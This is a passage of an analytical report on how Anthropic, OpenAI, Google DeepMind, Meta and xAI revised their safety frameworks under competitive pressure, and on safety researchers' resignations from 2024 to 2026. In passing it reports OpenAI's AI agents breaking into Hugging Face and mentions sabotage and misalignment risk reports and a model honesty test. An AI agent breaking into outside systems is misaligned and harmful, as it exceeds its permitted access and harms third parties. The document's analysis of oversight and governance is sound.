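The timing of the change on 14 May 2025 makes it harder to accept at face value. Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model it protected with ASL-3. Under the old text, the only insiders Anthropic did not have to defend against were highly sophisticated employees working for a foreign state. The new text excluded all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic said that the weapons threat came from large numbers of people using a model without its safeguards, and that these people were more likely to get around the safeguards than to steal the model. It also said that few employees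 would be able to steal it.

That argument is reasonable but incomplete, because one thief could publish a stolen model and give everyone a copy without safeguards. Anthropic didn't mention rivals, so the change is not direct evidence of race pressure. But without the change, the company might have had to either delay its best model or break its own policy.

### The February 2026 rewrite

Another of Anthropic's thresholds was a model's ability to fully automate the work of a junior AI researcher. Anthropic had promised extra precautions once a model reached it, including a written case about the danger of models pursuing goals of their own. On 10 February 2026 it said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold, but that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult". It published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway.

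Two weeks later Anthropic replaced the whole policy with its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which separates what the company plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The recommendations for the industry are much more demanding, and Anthropic says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally." Under them, a developer whose AI can automate or greatly speed up research should be able to argue strongly that even state-backed thieves could not cause a catastrophe with its models, that its own chief executive could not misuse them, and that the models have no dangerous goals.

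In exchange, the company took on several reporting duties. It publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which lists goals, and publicly grades its own progress on them, though it says the goals are "not hard commitments". According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company completed one goal in October 2026, almost three months early. It had built an automated system to find ways around its biological weapons safeguards, and compared the results with what outsiders had found between April and September.

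Every three to six months, Anthropic must also publish a risk report explaining why it thinks the benefits of its models justify their dangers. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) bases its assessment of misalignment (AI pursuing goals its developer did not intend) on eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to be very good at acting covertly and that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. The report also includes a review of this assessment by Claude, which is hardly an independent check because Claude is Anthropic's own model.

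A report must have outside review only if it covers a "highly capable" model (one that crosses the threshold for automated AI research) and omits information that a reader would need to judge the risk. Another rule deals with competition. Anthropic may find that AI systems like its own are imposing a high risk, but argue that it adds little to the risk rivals already create. If that argument plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, the board and the company's independent trust must both approve the report. Without this rule, two executives could have approved it by themselves.

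### When Anthropic would still stop

The remaining promises to delay in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, are in an appendix on competitors. They apply to highly capable models, and their wording is the same as in February.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has such a model or will imminently have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will | To delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
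| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | To match or exceed their overall safety, and to delay until it can |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

Anthropic is no longer obliged to stop in a close race with a careless rival. Its old policy would have required it to stop unless it used the exception in a footnote and publicly explained why. In the 2013 race model of Armstrong and colleagues, when everyone's capability is known, the leader takes only as much care as its lead allows. Anthropic has adopted a similar rule, although it tries to soften the result by asking more of everyone when rivals are also careful.

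The evidence required by the appendix will be hard to get. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to know whether one of these situations applies. In 2026 no company seemed to hold the technical lead for much more than half a year, so it is hard to imagine "clear evidence" that nobody else would soon catch up. A single secretive competitor could also prevent Anthropic from establishing that every competitor was careful.

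Critics feared that the appendix would become a complete list of when Anthropic would pause. In April 2026 the company replied that it had always been free to pause in other cases, and made this clearer in version 3.1. By July, Anthropic had written in the appendix that it "would strongly consider pausing development and/or deployment" to make its models safer in situations the table does not cover. This states an intention, and Anthropic could release a model without breaking it.

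### The argument over pausing alone

Anthropic's main reason for the rewrite was that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. It argued that if one developer stopped to improve its safeguards while the others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic said this situation "has not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for.

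Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that it had not made sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". Semafor also reported the remark, without naming him, and added that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators.

This argument is stronger against a long pause than a short one. Suppose a careful developer is six months ahead of a careless one and needs two months to finish its safeguards. It can stop, finish them and still be four months ahead, so the careless developer never sets the pace. If the safeguards take nine months, the careless developer overtakes it after six. The old promise had no time limit, so it could have required the longer pause. Anthropic's argument is a good one against such an open-ended promise, but it does not show that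 a company should refuse to promise a pause of a few weeks.

Falling behind for a while is also less serious than losing the ability to do research. Anthropic's revenue kept growing in the third quarter of 2026 even though its models were less popular, and its reserves could now fund a long pause. Anthropic made the promise in 2023, when it depended on its next funding round and the argument against pausing alone was more convincing than it is now.

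A credible promise might also slow rivals down, as it does in the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues. Conditional promises are weaker. Suppose two developers each promise to be careful if they have strong evidence that the other is. If both start out careful and can prove it, their promises require them to stay careful. But if neither can prove it, both can be careless without breaking their promises.

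Holden Karnofsky, an Anthropic employee writing in a personal capacity, defended the rewrite in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He expected some readers to be upset at the loss of "hard commitments", but pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy. Anthropic had also warned in earlier versions that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He conceded that people could easily have got the impression that the company was binding itself.

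Some readers thought the company's own staff had created that impression. In the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one critic recalled that in almost every conversation about the policy, employees had called it an explicit commitment and invited him to hold Anthropic to it. He made an exception for Karnofsky, whom he had found consistent. Another commenter disputed that exception because Karnofsky had written a report in favour of if-then commitments, the kind of promise Anthropic was now abandoning.

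Karnofsky and his critics can both be right about the facts. The written policy allowed Anthropic to change its commitments, but some people trusted the company because employees told them it would not. Those people may have taken jobs there or defended it in public as a result. Whether Anthropic broke a promise depends on whether employees' statements count as well as the text. Either way, rivals and recruits will have less reason to trust its next promise, because they now know it may change a commitment before keeping it becomes burdensome.

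*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), cautiously supports Anthropic's rewrite of its policy. It considers the roadmap and risk reports valuable, though they still rely largely on self-reporting. The main risk it identifies is that other developers will use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their commitments without adopting the new reports. On balance, it prefers honesty about a company's limits to "commitments that won't be followed in practice", but says the final judgment depends on how Anthropic and its rivals behave.

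That preference is sensible if Anthropic would have broken the old promise. But when a company expects to break a safety promise under competition, that is rather strong evidence of race pressure, and a more honest policy makes the pressure visible without reducing it.

Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, was harsher in October 2026, in an exchange Mowshowitz describes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Calvin listed the rewrite among his reasons to doubt what kind of company Anthropic was, along with a comment he attributed to the company that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei countered with a list of sacrifices Anthropic had made, including strict filters on biology questions and a delay to its Mythos model. Mowshowitz agreed that these were significant sacrifices, but thought that other considerations had forced several of them.

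### Anthropic reaches the AI research threshold

Anthropic has revised the threshold for automated AI research more than any other since February 2026. In version 3.0, the threshold was a model that "could compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Version 3.1 explained that doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough, because twice the effort need not produce twice the progress. Version 3.4 also excluded cases where AI contributes enormously but only offsets a slowdown elsewhere, leaving the overall pace of progress unchanged. Anthropic's reason was that the threshold is supposed to identify the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement.

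In the policy's example of doubling, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, so overall progress is 9-fold. Doubling the rate fits two such years into one, for 81-fold progress. AI must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to still greater acceleration. Alternatively, Anthropic would count the threshold as met if its models could replace its entire research and engineering staff at no more than five times the cost.

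*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces what happened next through Anthropic's filings. In its August risk report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than double. METR, which reviewed that part of the report with access to the private version, calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's figures. In the policy's example, a factor of 1.97 gives about 76-fold progress, while a factor of two gives 81-fold. Nobody can measure AI progress precisely enough to be confident about such a small gap. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned towards thinking it had not.

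METR also thought that the public version understated the acceleration. This criticism counts in favour of the new policy, because it shows that the review was more than publicity, and the 2023 policy did not require public outside reviews of this kind. Anthropic had not designated any model as highly capable at the time, so it seems to have accepted more scrutiny than the new policy required, unless its trust had used a power it gained in April to ask for a review.

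On 2 November, Anthropic told investors that it might be about to meet the threshold. According to the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, that model did not meet it. On 10 November, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. The last two statements can both be true, because the current wording counts acceleration that Anthropic expects as well as acceleration it has observed. Version 3.0 did not mention expectations, so the revised threshold is stricter in this respect.

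The determination did not require Anthropic to stop anything. Anthropic had already planned to record all its critical AI development and have AI search the records for security threats. It had also planned to test its models' goals more rigorously and submit risk reports to an outside reviewer. Anthropic said it was still "evaluating the implications". Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură*, a Romanian report based on Gizmodo, says the founders had told investors that safe development might require slower growth in capabilities, especially when AI was driving that growth.

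Under the 2025 versions, a model that caused this much acceleration would have needed security strong enough to resist theft by foreign states, and Anthropic would have had to pause training if it could not provide that security. The comparison isn't exact, because the old threshold applied to an actual model and Anthropic reached the new one by forecast. But the February rewrite removed the automatic stop less than nine months before Anthropic declared that it had reached the most serious threshold in its policy.

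### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI published its first Preparedness Framework in December 2023. Under the framework, OpenAI scored models in four areas: hacking, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, and the ability to act autonomously. The company would not release a model that still scored above "medium" in any area after it had added safeguards.

OpenAI replaced this version of its Preparedness Framework on 15 April 2025, four days after the *Financial Times* report on its shortened tests. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), it said that it wanted a sharper focus on the most important risks and stronger requirements for what counts as reducing them enough. The new framework has two levels: High, which requires adequate safeguards before a model's release, and Critical, which also requires them during development.

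In the sentence that attracted the most attention, OpenAI wrote that it "may adjust" its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model with weaker protection, as Fortune (2025) reported. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with threats to humanity's survival, thought the race to the bottom was speeding up.

Many critics of the clause passed over its conditions. The Decoder noted that OpenAI could adjust its requirements only if overall risk did not rise. OpenAI also promised to confirm that the situation had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. These conditions rule out a secret race to the bottom but still allow a gradual, public one. If a rival's safeguards fall from 10 to 4 on some scale, OpenAI could lower its own from 10 to 5 and still have the stronger safeguards.

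OpenAI removed persuasion from the list of capabilities it tracks, and planned to address it through its rules for users and by monitoring for misuse. Fortune reported criticism that tests for whether a model could spread disinformation and undermine democracy had become voluntary. Persuasiveness is not always harmful, though. Researchers at Cornell and MIT found that conversations with chatbots led some people to question conspiracy theories.

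In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz objected to the criteria a risk must meet before OpenAI tracks it. The risk must be plausible, measurable, severe and new, and its harm must be immediate or irreversible. OpenAI would therefore not track a serious danger that nobody can yet measure. He also warned that OpenAI's list of changes was incomplete and doubted that layering several ordinary safeguards would be enough for Critical models. He acknowledged that other developers were doing some of the same things.

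The new version was also stricter in places, as OpenAI began to require written reports on how well its safeguards work in addition to reports on capabilities. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to meet new legal requirements in California and the European Union, and said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach. The Frontier Governance Framework covers released models and, in some cases, models OpenAI uses internally.

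California requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish under its law, so a company has a reason to put its most ambitious promises elsewhere. Separate compliance frameworks therefore deserve some suspicion. Calvin made this complaint about Anthropic, saying it was the first company to write a weaker compliance framework and that the document contained nothing binding about its internal use of models. This incentive can weaken commitments, but it has little to do with competition from rivals.

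*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI was revising its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, and its unreleased Astra model was close to the Critical level for hacking. On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached that level. It had not yet published a new framework, and the announcement linked to the 2025 version.

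By late November, OpenAI still did not appear to have published a revised framework. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes reviews at each stage from research to release, written arguments that a model is safe enough for a particular use, and stricter requirements on models' behaviour that slow its releases. These practices may become part of the revised framework, but until they do, OpenAI can change them without changing any formal commitment.

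### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024 and revised it in February and September 2025. In the February version, Google warned that its adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether other organizations adopted similar ones. This clause is broader than OpenAI's and requires no announcement. In September, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework, Google added a threshold for models that can manipulate people on a large scale, so it was not simply copying OpenAI's omissions.

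Meta's framework of February 2025 depended on rivals' releases in a less obvious way. Its thresholds applied to models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, which excluded models that added nothing to what people could already do. If a competitor released a dangerous model first, an equally dangerous model from Meta might no longer be unique, and Meta's obligations could shrink without it invoking a clause or changing its policy.

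xAI published a draft of its safety commitments in February 2025, missed its own May target for a final version, and released one on 20 August, the same day as the late model card for Grok 4. The final version sets unusually specific limits. For example, a model must lie in fewer than half of the cases in one honesty test. This limit is precise enough to check easily, but so generous that meeting it is weak evidence of safety.

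### Whether anyone has used a competitor clause

There is no public sign that OpenAI has used its clause. Because it promised to announce any adjustment, its silence is fairly good evidence that it has not, at least formally. Silence from Google or Meta would not be such evidence, since Google could rely on its clause, and Meta on its threshold, without telling anyone.

Anthropic's appendix differs in that it mostly sets out when the company must delay, not when it may relax. Nothing public shows that the appendix has come into force, even after the determination of 10 November. Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models on 30 November, but it could have done so without the appendix because it is generally free to pause.

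Anthropic's February rewrite came closest to invoking such a clause. Anthropic changed the policy because it expected to later face a rival that had crossed a threshold without proper safeguards. It did not use the old footnote, which would have required it to identify a rival that had already done so. A clause that permits lower safeguards only after a rival misbehaves offers little protection if the developer can rewrite the policy first.

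The table lists the changes by Anthropic and OpenAI with the reasons the companies gave.

| Date | Change | Direction | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic tests every six months, not three, and adds a threshold for AI research | Mixed | Frequent tests were crowding out better ones |
| March 2025 | Anthropic drops its duty to define the next level's tests in advance, and adds a threshold for state weapons programmes | Mixed | Capabilities do not arrive in neat levels |
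| April 2025 | OpenAI adds a competitor clause and reports on safeguards, and stops tracking persuasion | Mixed | To focus on the most important risks, and to respond if rivals change the level of danger |
| May 2025 | Anthropic excludes all sophisticated insiders from its ASL-3 security standard | Looser | Theft by insiders adds little to the risks in question |
| February 2026 | Anthropic ends its general promise to pause, and adds roadmaps, risk reports and outside review | Mixed, but looser on pausing | A lone pause could make the world less safe |
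| 2 April 2026 | Anthropic clarifies the AI research threshold and its freedom to pause | Mixed, minor | Readers had found the wording unclear |
| 29 April 2026 | Anthropic lets its trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers | Stricter | None in the changelog |
| 26 May 2026 | Anthropic redefines its threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons | Mixed | To match the threat more closely |
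| 28 May 2026 | OpenAI adds a framework for its legal duties | Stricter | New laws |
| July 2026 | Anthropic narrows the AI research threshold, discloses redactions and lets fewer staff see full risk reports | Mixed | To identify only runaway progress, and to protect secrets as the company grows |

In May 2026, the threshold for novel weapons became harder to meet in one respect and easier in another. Before then, a model met it by significantly helping a capable team, and the weapon had to be far worse than COVID-19. Afterwards, the model had to substitute for one of the world's few leading specialists, but the weapon only had to be comparable to COVID-19.

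### Stated reasons and actual conduct

The timing of Anthropic's February rewrite does not by itself show why the company loosened its policy. Sales were growing extremely fast, but staff were also finding a threshold difficult to rule out, and there was little political support for regulation. Any of these could explain the change. Stated reasons are more direct evidence, because the people who made the decision know things about it that outsiders can only infer. In explaining the change, Anthropic and Kaplan both named competitors.

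They had some incentive to cite competition, because saying that rivals would not stop sounds better than saying that the safeguards were too expensive or that they could not tell whether they had crossed the line. But this explanation can also hurt a company that recruits people on its reputation for caution, since the company is admitting that its competitors limit how cautious it will be. Anthropic could have given only technical reasons, as it did in May 2025. The explanation is therefore probably sincere, though it may be incomplete.

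Anthropic's rewrite of its safety commitments supports the claim that competition weakens such commitments much more than it supports the claim that commercial income does. Anthropic said that less careful developers would shape the technology if it paused, and a charity with no revenue could make the same argument. Anthropic did not say that it would lose customers by pausing.

Developers have also tended to loosen promises when those promises were about to matter. Anthropic narrowed its security standard eight days before first applying it. Two weeks after saying that reaching a threshold was hard to rule out, it dropped its general promise to pause. An innocent explanation is that companies examine a definition closely only when they have to use it. If that fully explained the timing, they should tighten about as many promises as they loosen. Both of these changes reduced what Anthropic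 had to do, but two cases are too few to show whether the innocent explanation is sufficient.

A company can weaken its written rules and still do more than they require, especially after something has gone wrong, so these changes don't prove that the developers became less careful in practice. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI introduced new monitoring that requires about 20% more computing power, according to Constantin. That is twice the 10% in Addison's example of a cost that a large company would resist, and OpenAI accepted it while its 2025 framework, which contains the competitor clause, was still in place. Anthropic delayed Mythos after dropping its general promise to pause.

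Weaker rules make it harder to object when a company takes fewer precautions. Anthropic's employees can report a breach of the policy anonymously, and some of those reports can reach the board. Under the old text, an employee who believed a dangerous model lacked its required safeguards could have reported its release as a breach. The same release may now comply with the policy if a careless rival is close behind, and the employee would have to persuade Anthropic's executives to give up something the rules allow.

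## Departures and protests of safety staff

Since early 2024, staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers have resigned, warned the public and organized with colleagues when they could not persuade executives. Their stated reasons are useful because they saw decisions that outsiders could not. But people also leave for better jobs, and the few who explain themselves in public may not be typical.

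### OpenAI in 2024

OpenAI set up its Superalignment team in July 2023 to work out how people could control AI far more capable than themselves. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the company's chief scientist, led it with Jan Leike, an alignment researcher. Both announced their resignations on 14 May 2024, the day after OpenAI launched GPT-4o. Within days the company dissolved the team and moved its remaining members to other research groups.

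On 17 May, Leike gave his reasons for leaving. He said that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities, that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, and that safety had "taken a back seat to shiny products" (Fortune, 2024). He joined Anthropic before the end of the month. Sutskever made no complaint. He said he was confident that OpenAI would build safe AGI and that he was leaving for a project that meant a lot to him personally. That project was Safe Superintelligence, a company whose founders promised to protect its work from "short-term commercial pressures". This suggests that Sutskever considered such pressures a problem, though he never said they were why he left OpenAI.

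William Saunders, a member of OpenAI's Superalignment team, resigned in February 2024. He later compared the company to the *Titanic* and said its leaders put new products first. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance, left in April because he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly around the time it built AGI. In June he told the *New York Times* that the company was "recklessly racing" to build AGI first. According to Fortune's report on the May departures, OpenAI also dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, another member of the Superalignment team, for leaking information. He said he had only sent outside researchers a harmless document for comment, and that the company had also objected to a security memo he had sent to the board.

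John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who had taken over Leike's alignment work, moved to Anthropic in August. *OpenAI is suffering an exodus of senior talent* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024) described his move as part of a leadership shake-up in which another executive left and OpenAI's president took a sabbatical. Schulman wanted to concentrate on alignment and do more technical work. He denied that OpenAI had failed to support alignment research.

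Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on its readiness for AGI, left in October, and the company disbanded his team. He wanted to publish more freely and be independent of the industry he wrote about. He also thought neither OpenAI nor any other frontier laboratory was ready for AGI. His farewell post may hint at larger frustrations, as Obsolete's *End of an Era* suggests, but he did not say he left because of competition. Steven Adler, a safety researcher who left in November, blamed competition when he explained his departure in January 2025. He called the race to AGI "a very risky gamble" and said that even a laboratory that wanted to be responsible would face rivals willing to cut corners.

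### The computing power promised to the Superalignment team

Leike's complaint about computing power concerns a public promise OpenAI made when it founded the Superalignment team. The company pledged the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by that date, for use over four years. In May 2024, Jeremy Kahn reported in Fortune that OpenAI had never delivered it. About half a dozen people familiar with the team told him that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly refused its requests for chips, even though the team's total use never came close to 20%.

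Kahn's sources also said that the team never learned how OpenAI would calculate the 20%. The team might get the full share every year, 5% a year for four years, or very little at first and most in the last year. Under the last interpretation, OpenAI had not yet broken its promise when it closed the team after ten months, though no team remained to receive the rest.

The pledge referred to the computing power OpenAI had in July 2023, so it also became easier to keep as the company grew. If, for example, OpenAI had 100 units that month and 400 a year later, the whole pledge of 20 units would be 5% of the later total, and a yearly instalment of 5 units would be just over 1%.

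OpenAI's chip shortage affected customers as well as safety researchers. In November 2023 the company stopped accepting new subscribers to the paid version of ChatGPT because it could not serve them all. But a fixed share of computing power is most useful in a shortage, and demand for the company's product was growing quickly when, according to these accounts, its leaders turned the safety team down. No other departure provides such direct evidence that product pressure reduced caution, because computing power is something a developer gives up for safety. However, the evidence comes from Leike and anonymous sources, and OpenAI published no figures that could confirm or refute their accounts.

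### Departures in 2025 and 2026

The evidence from xAI is thin. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder, left in August 2025 to start an investment firm that would support AI safety research. In January 2026 CNN reported that three members of xAI's small safety team had recently left without giving a reason. A month later one former employee told The Verge that safety was "a dead org" at the company. Another said that Musk wanted a less restrained model because he saw safety as a kind of censorship. If so, xAI took little care because of Musk's own view of the danger, and he might have done the same without rivals.

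Zoë Hitzig, a researcher at OpenAI, resigned in February 2026 when the company began testing advertisements in ChatGPT. In the *New York Times* she warned that advertising would give OpenAI strong incentives to override its own rules. Her complaint was about revenue, and she worried more about users being manipulated than about catastrophe.

Mrinank Sharma, who led research on safeguards at Anthropic, left the same month. He wrote that he and his colleagues "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most", as quoted in The Decoder's *Anthropic's head of Safeguards Research warns of declining company values on departure*. The article, not Sharma, links this to Anthropic's need to raise billions of dollars. In the quoted passage, he mentions no rival or product and says he has seen the same thing in himself and in society at large.

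Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August 2026 to join METR. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026), he says that competition makes every frontier company underinvest in safety because "the cost of falling behind is too high". He doesn't single out Anthropic. He writes that his former colleagues feel trapped because they can either stay and risk taking part in enormous harm, or leave and see less conscientious people replace them. Benton thinks that merely holding AI progress at its current pace could be a win, but that companies that jointly agreed to restrain themselves would risk antitrust prosecution.

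Benton published his reasons that September because of Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic three days earlier. Coxon, 27, worked on pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building a model, and was not on the safety staff. He had moved from OpenAI earlier in the year because of Anthropic's reputation for safety, according to a *Wall Street Journal* interview relayed by the Greek news site Reporter. He found Anthropic's efforts sincere but concluded that no company could develop AGI responsibly without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown. He wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic were "gambling with our lives".

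Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that Coxon had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat a competitor. He expected it to happen as the pressure grew, because people under pressure to race "have to cut corners". His warning, from the most widely read resignation of the period, is therefore a prediction about race pressure by someone who had looked for its effects at Anthropic and not found them. However, he had been there for only four months, and people who train models may not see how a company decides whether to release them.

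Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research and once managed Benton, replied publicly that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet. Hubinger, who by Benton's account puts the chance that AI kills everyone above 10%, stayed at Anthropic. Someone who thinks the danger is that large can reasonably leave to avoid contributing to it or stay to reduce it, so resignations are a poor guide to how worried the staff are.

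### What the reasons have in common

The table leaves out Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI dismissed, and the three people who left xAI without explanation.

| Person | Company | Left | Main stated reason | Named competition or product pressure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saunders | OpenAI | February 2024 | Products came before safety | Yes, products |
| Kokotajlo | OpenAI | April 2024 | Lost confidence in the company's conduct | Yes, the race to AGI |
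| Sutskever | OpenAI | May 2024 | A personal project | No |
| Leike | OpenAI | May 2024 | Disagreement over priorities | Yes, products |
| Schulman | OpenAI | August 2024 | More alignment research | No |
| Brundage | OpenAI | October 2024 | Freedom to publish, independence | No |
| Adler | OpenAI | November 2024 | The pace of AI development | Yes, the race to AGI |
| Babuschkin | xAI | August 2025 | His own investment firm | No |
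| Sharma | Anthropic | February 2026 | Difficulty of living by one's values | No |
| Hitzig | OpenAI | February 2026 | Advertising in ChatGPT | Yes, revenue |
| Benton | Anthropic | August 2026 | To provide outside checks | Yes, competition among developers |
| Coxon | Anthropic | September 2026 | Both companies were racing recklessly | Yes, the race to superintelligence |

Seven of the twelve named competition or product pressure, and only these seven count as evidence for the prediction that gradual progress would weaken caution. Saunders, Leike and Hitzig complained about products or revenue at OpenAI, as the prediction would suggest. The other four complained about a race to build the most powerful AI, which developers could fund with investors' money without selling anything. Neither Coxon nor Benton said that Anthropic's sales, which grew enormously while they worked there, had made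 the company less careful.

Leike and Saunders described what they had seen inside OpenAI. Benton makes a broader claim that companies underinvest in safety, and he gives no example of a safety measure that Anthropic dropped because of a rival.

### How many people left

The best-known figure comes from Kokotajlo, who told Fortune in August 2024 that nearly half of the OpenAI staff working on the long-term risks of AI had left within several months (Goldman, 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*). His estimate rests on his own count, in which the group shrank from about 30 people to about 16. He had left in April, so he must have relied on what former colleagues told him about later departures. He described people giving up one by one, not a coordinated walkout.

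Other publications soon distorted the figure. Obsolete wrote that "more than half" had left. Tech.co's *Half of OpenAI’s Safety Team Quit as Concerns Over AGI Mount* treats the group as the Superalignment team, which OpenAI had dissolved three months earlier. A loss of 14 people out of 30 is 47%. Two more departures would make it "more than half", and the count depends on who is considered a safety researcher. More than 14 people must have left if OpenAI hired anyone for this work in the meantime, and fewer if it only moved some of the 14 to other duties.

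Ordinary turnover is unlikely to explain the loss of long-term safety staff at OpenAI in 2024. SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks careers, estimated in 2025 that OpenAI kept 67% of its employees for two years, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind and 80% at Anthropic. At a steady rate, OpenAI would lose about 9.5% of its employees in six months, or three people out of 30. Kokotajlo's count is nearly five times that. The comparison is rough, since people in a small group often leave together when the company closes their project or their manager goes.

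OpenAI was also growing quickly, from about 770 employees in November 2023 to 1,700 about a year later, according to Obsolete. If the group had kept pace, it would have grown from 30 people to 66. If the counts are accurate, its share of the company fell from roughly 4% to 1%. Kokotajlo did not count other employees who worked on refusals, misuse and security, so OpenAI's safety work relative to its size did not necessarily fall as much.

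Nothing comparable exists for 2025 and 2026. Measuring whether safety staff were leaving faster would require the size of each team every year and a count of everyone who joined or left, including those who left without saying anything publicly. A list of public resignations includes only some of the departures. Suppose safety teams grew from 50 people to 500 while 10% left each year. Departures would rise from 5 a year to 50, and newspapers would report an exodus, even though each person's chance of leaving had not changed. Publicity also grows with interest in the subject. About 100 million people saw Coxon's posts within two days, according to the Associated Press's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), an audience that nobody leaving OpenAI in early 2024 could have expected.

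Many safety staff who leave one laboratory continue the same work at another. Leike and Schulman both went to Anthropic, as did Andrea Vallone, who had led research at OpenAI on how ChatGPT should respond to distressed users. SignalFire found that engineers at OpenAI were eight times as likely to leave for Anthropic as Anthropic's engineers were to leave for OpenAI. These moves don't reduce the total number of people working on safety. They fit Amodei's account of a race to the top, in which recruits reward the more careful company, although Anthropic's fast-rising shares may also have attracted them. But the company they leave may have fewer people to object to its plans, and OpenAI's decisions matter even if Anthropic's improve.

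### Contracts, shares and silence

Until May 2024, most people who left OpenAI risked losing money if they criticized it. Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that the company asked departing staff to sign an agreement never to disparage it, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. The agreement also forbade them to mention that it existed. Kokotajlo refused to sign and, according to the *New York Times*, expected to lose shares worth about $1.7 million, most of his family's wealth.

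After Piper's report, Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares and that he was embarrassed by the provision. The company removed the provision and released most former employees from their promises. Anthropic acknowledged in July 2024 that some of its severance agreements had contained similar terms, and said that people who had signed them were free to raise safety concerns. It later promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy not to use such terms to discourage people from raising those concerns.

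Because of the agreements, former employees' silence before mid-2024 is weak evidence that they were content. Some people who left OpenAI in 2022 or 2023 may have had the same complaints as Leike. If they did, the number of public critics rose in 2024 partly because speaking out had become less risky, and it would have risen even if conditions inside the company had stayed the same.

Even without a contract requiring silence, former employees who own a large stake in a company may keep quiet because they would lose money if their criticism damaged it. Coxon told Axios that he left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested, and so had nothing to gain from raising its value. This makes him more believable in one respect, but also unusual, since a colleague with three years' shares would have had much more to lose by speaking. Anthropic's listing in November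 2026 could increase departures, because more employees can afford to quit once they can sell their shares. A rise in resignations after that might only reflect their new wealth.

### Employees who stayed

Employees can restrain a board as well as a company, and the most powerful employee protest of the period supported a chief executive. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid, more than 700 of the company's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless he returned. He was back within five days. The dispute was not openly about safety, and Brundage was among the first to sign. But the staff were also waiting to sell shares at a valuation of about $86 billion, and the company's collapse would have ended the sale.

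On 4 June 2024 thirteen current and former employees, eleven from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, published an open letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Kokotajlo and Saunders signed it, and six others signed anonymously. They argued that AI companies have strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight, and asked for four things:

- no agreements that forbid criticism about risks
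- an anonymous way to report concerns to the board, regulators and an independent body
- a culture that allows open criticism
- no retaliation against people who go public after other channels fail

In CASMI's *The Open Letter*, a commentator at Northwestern University was disappointed that the signatories wrote about contracts instead of describing the dangers. The commentator underrated what the signatories were asking for, because outsiders knew little about how OpenAI tested its models or allocated its chips, and much of what they knew came from people who feared retaliation.

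The signatories got part of what they wanted. OpenAI had dropped its non-disparagement terms two weeks earlier. In September 2025 California passed a law that forbids frontier developers from punishing staff responsible for managing serious risks for reporting a catastrophic danger, and requires large developers to provide an anonymous reporting channel. The law might not cover an employee in Coxon's position, because he trained models and did not manage their risks.

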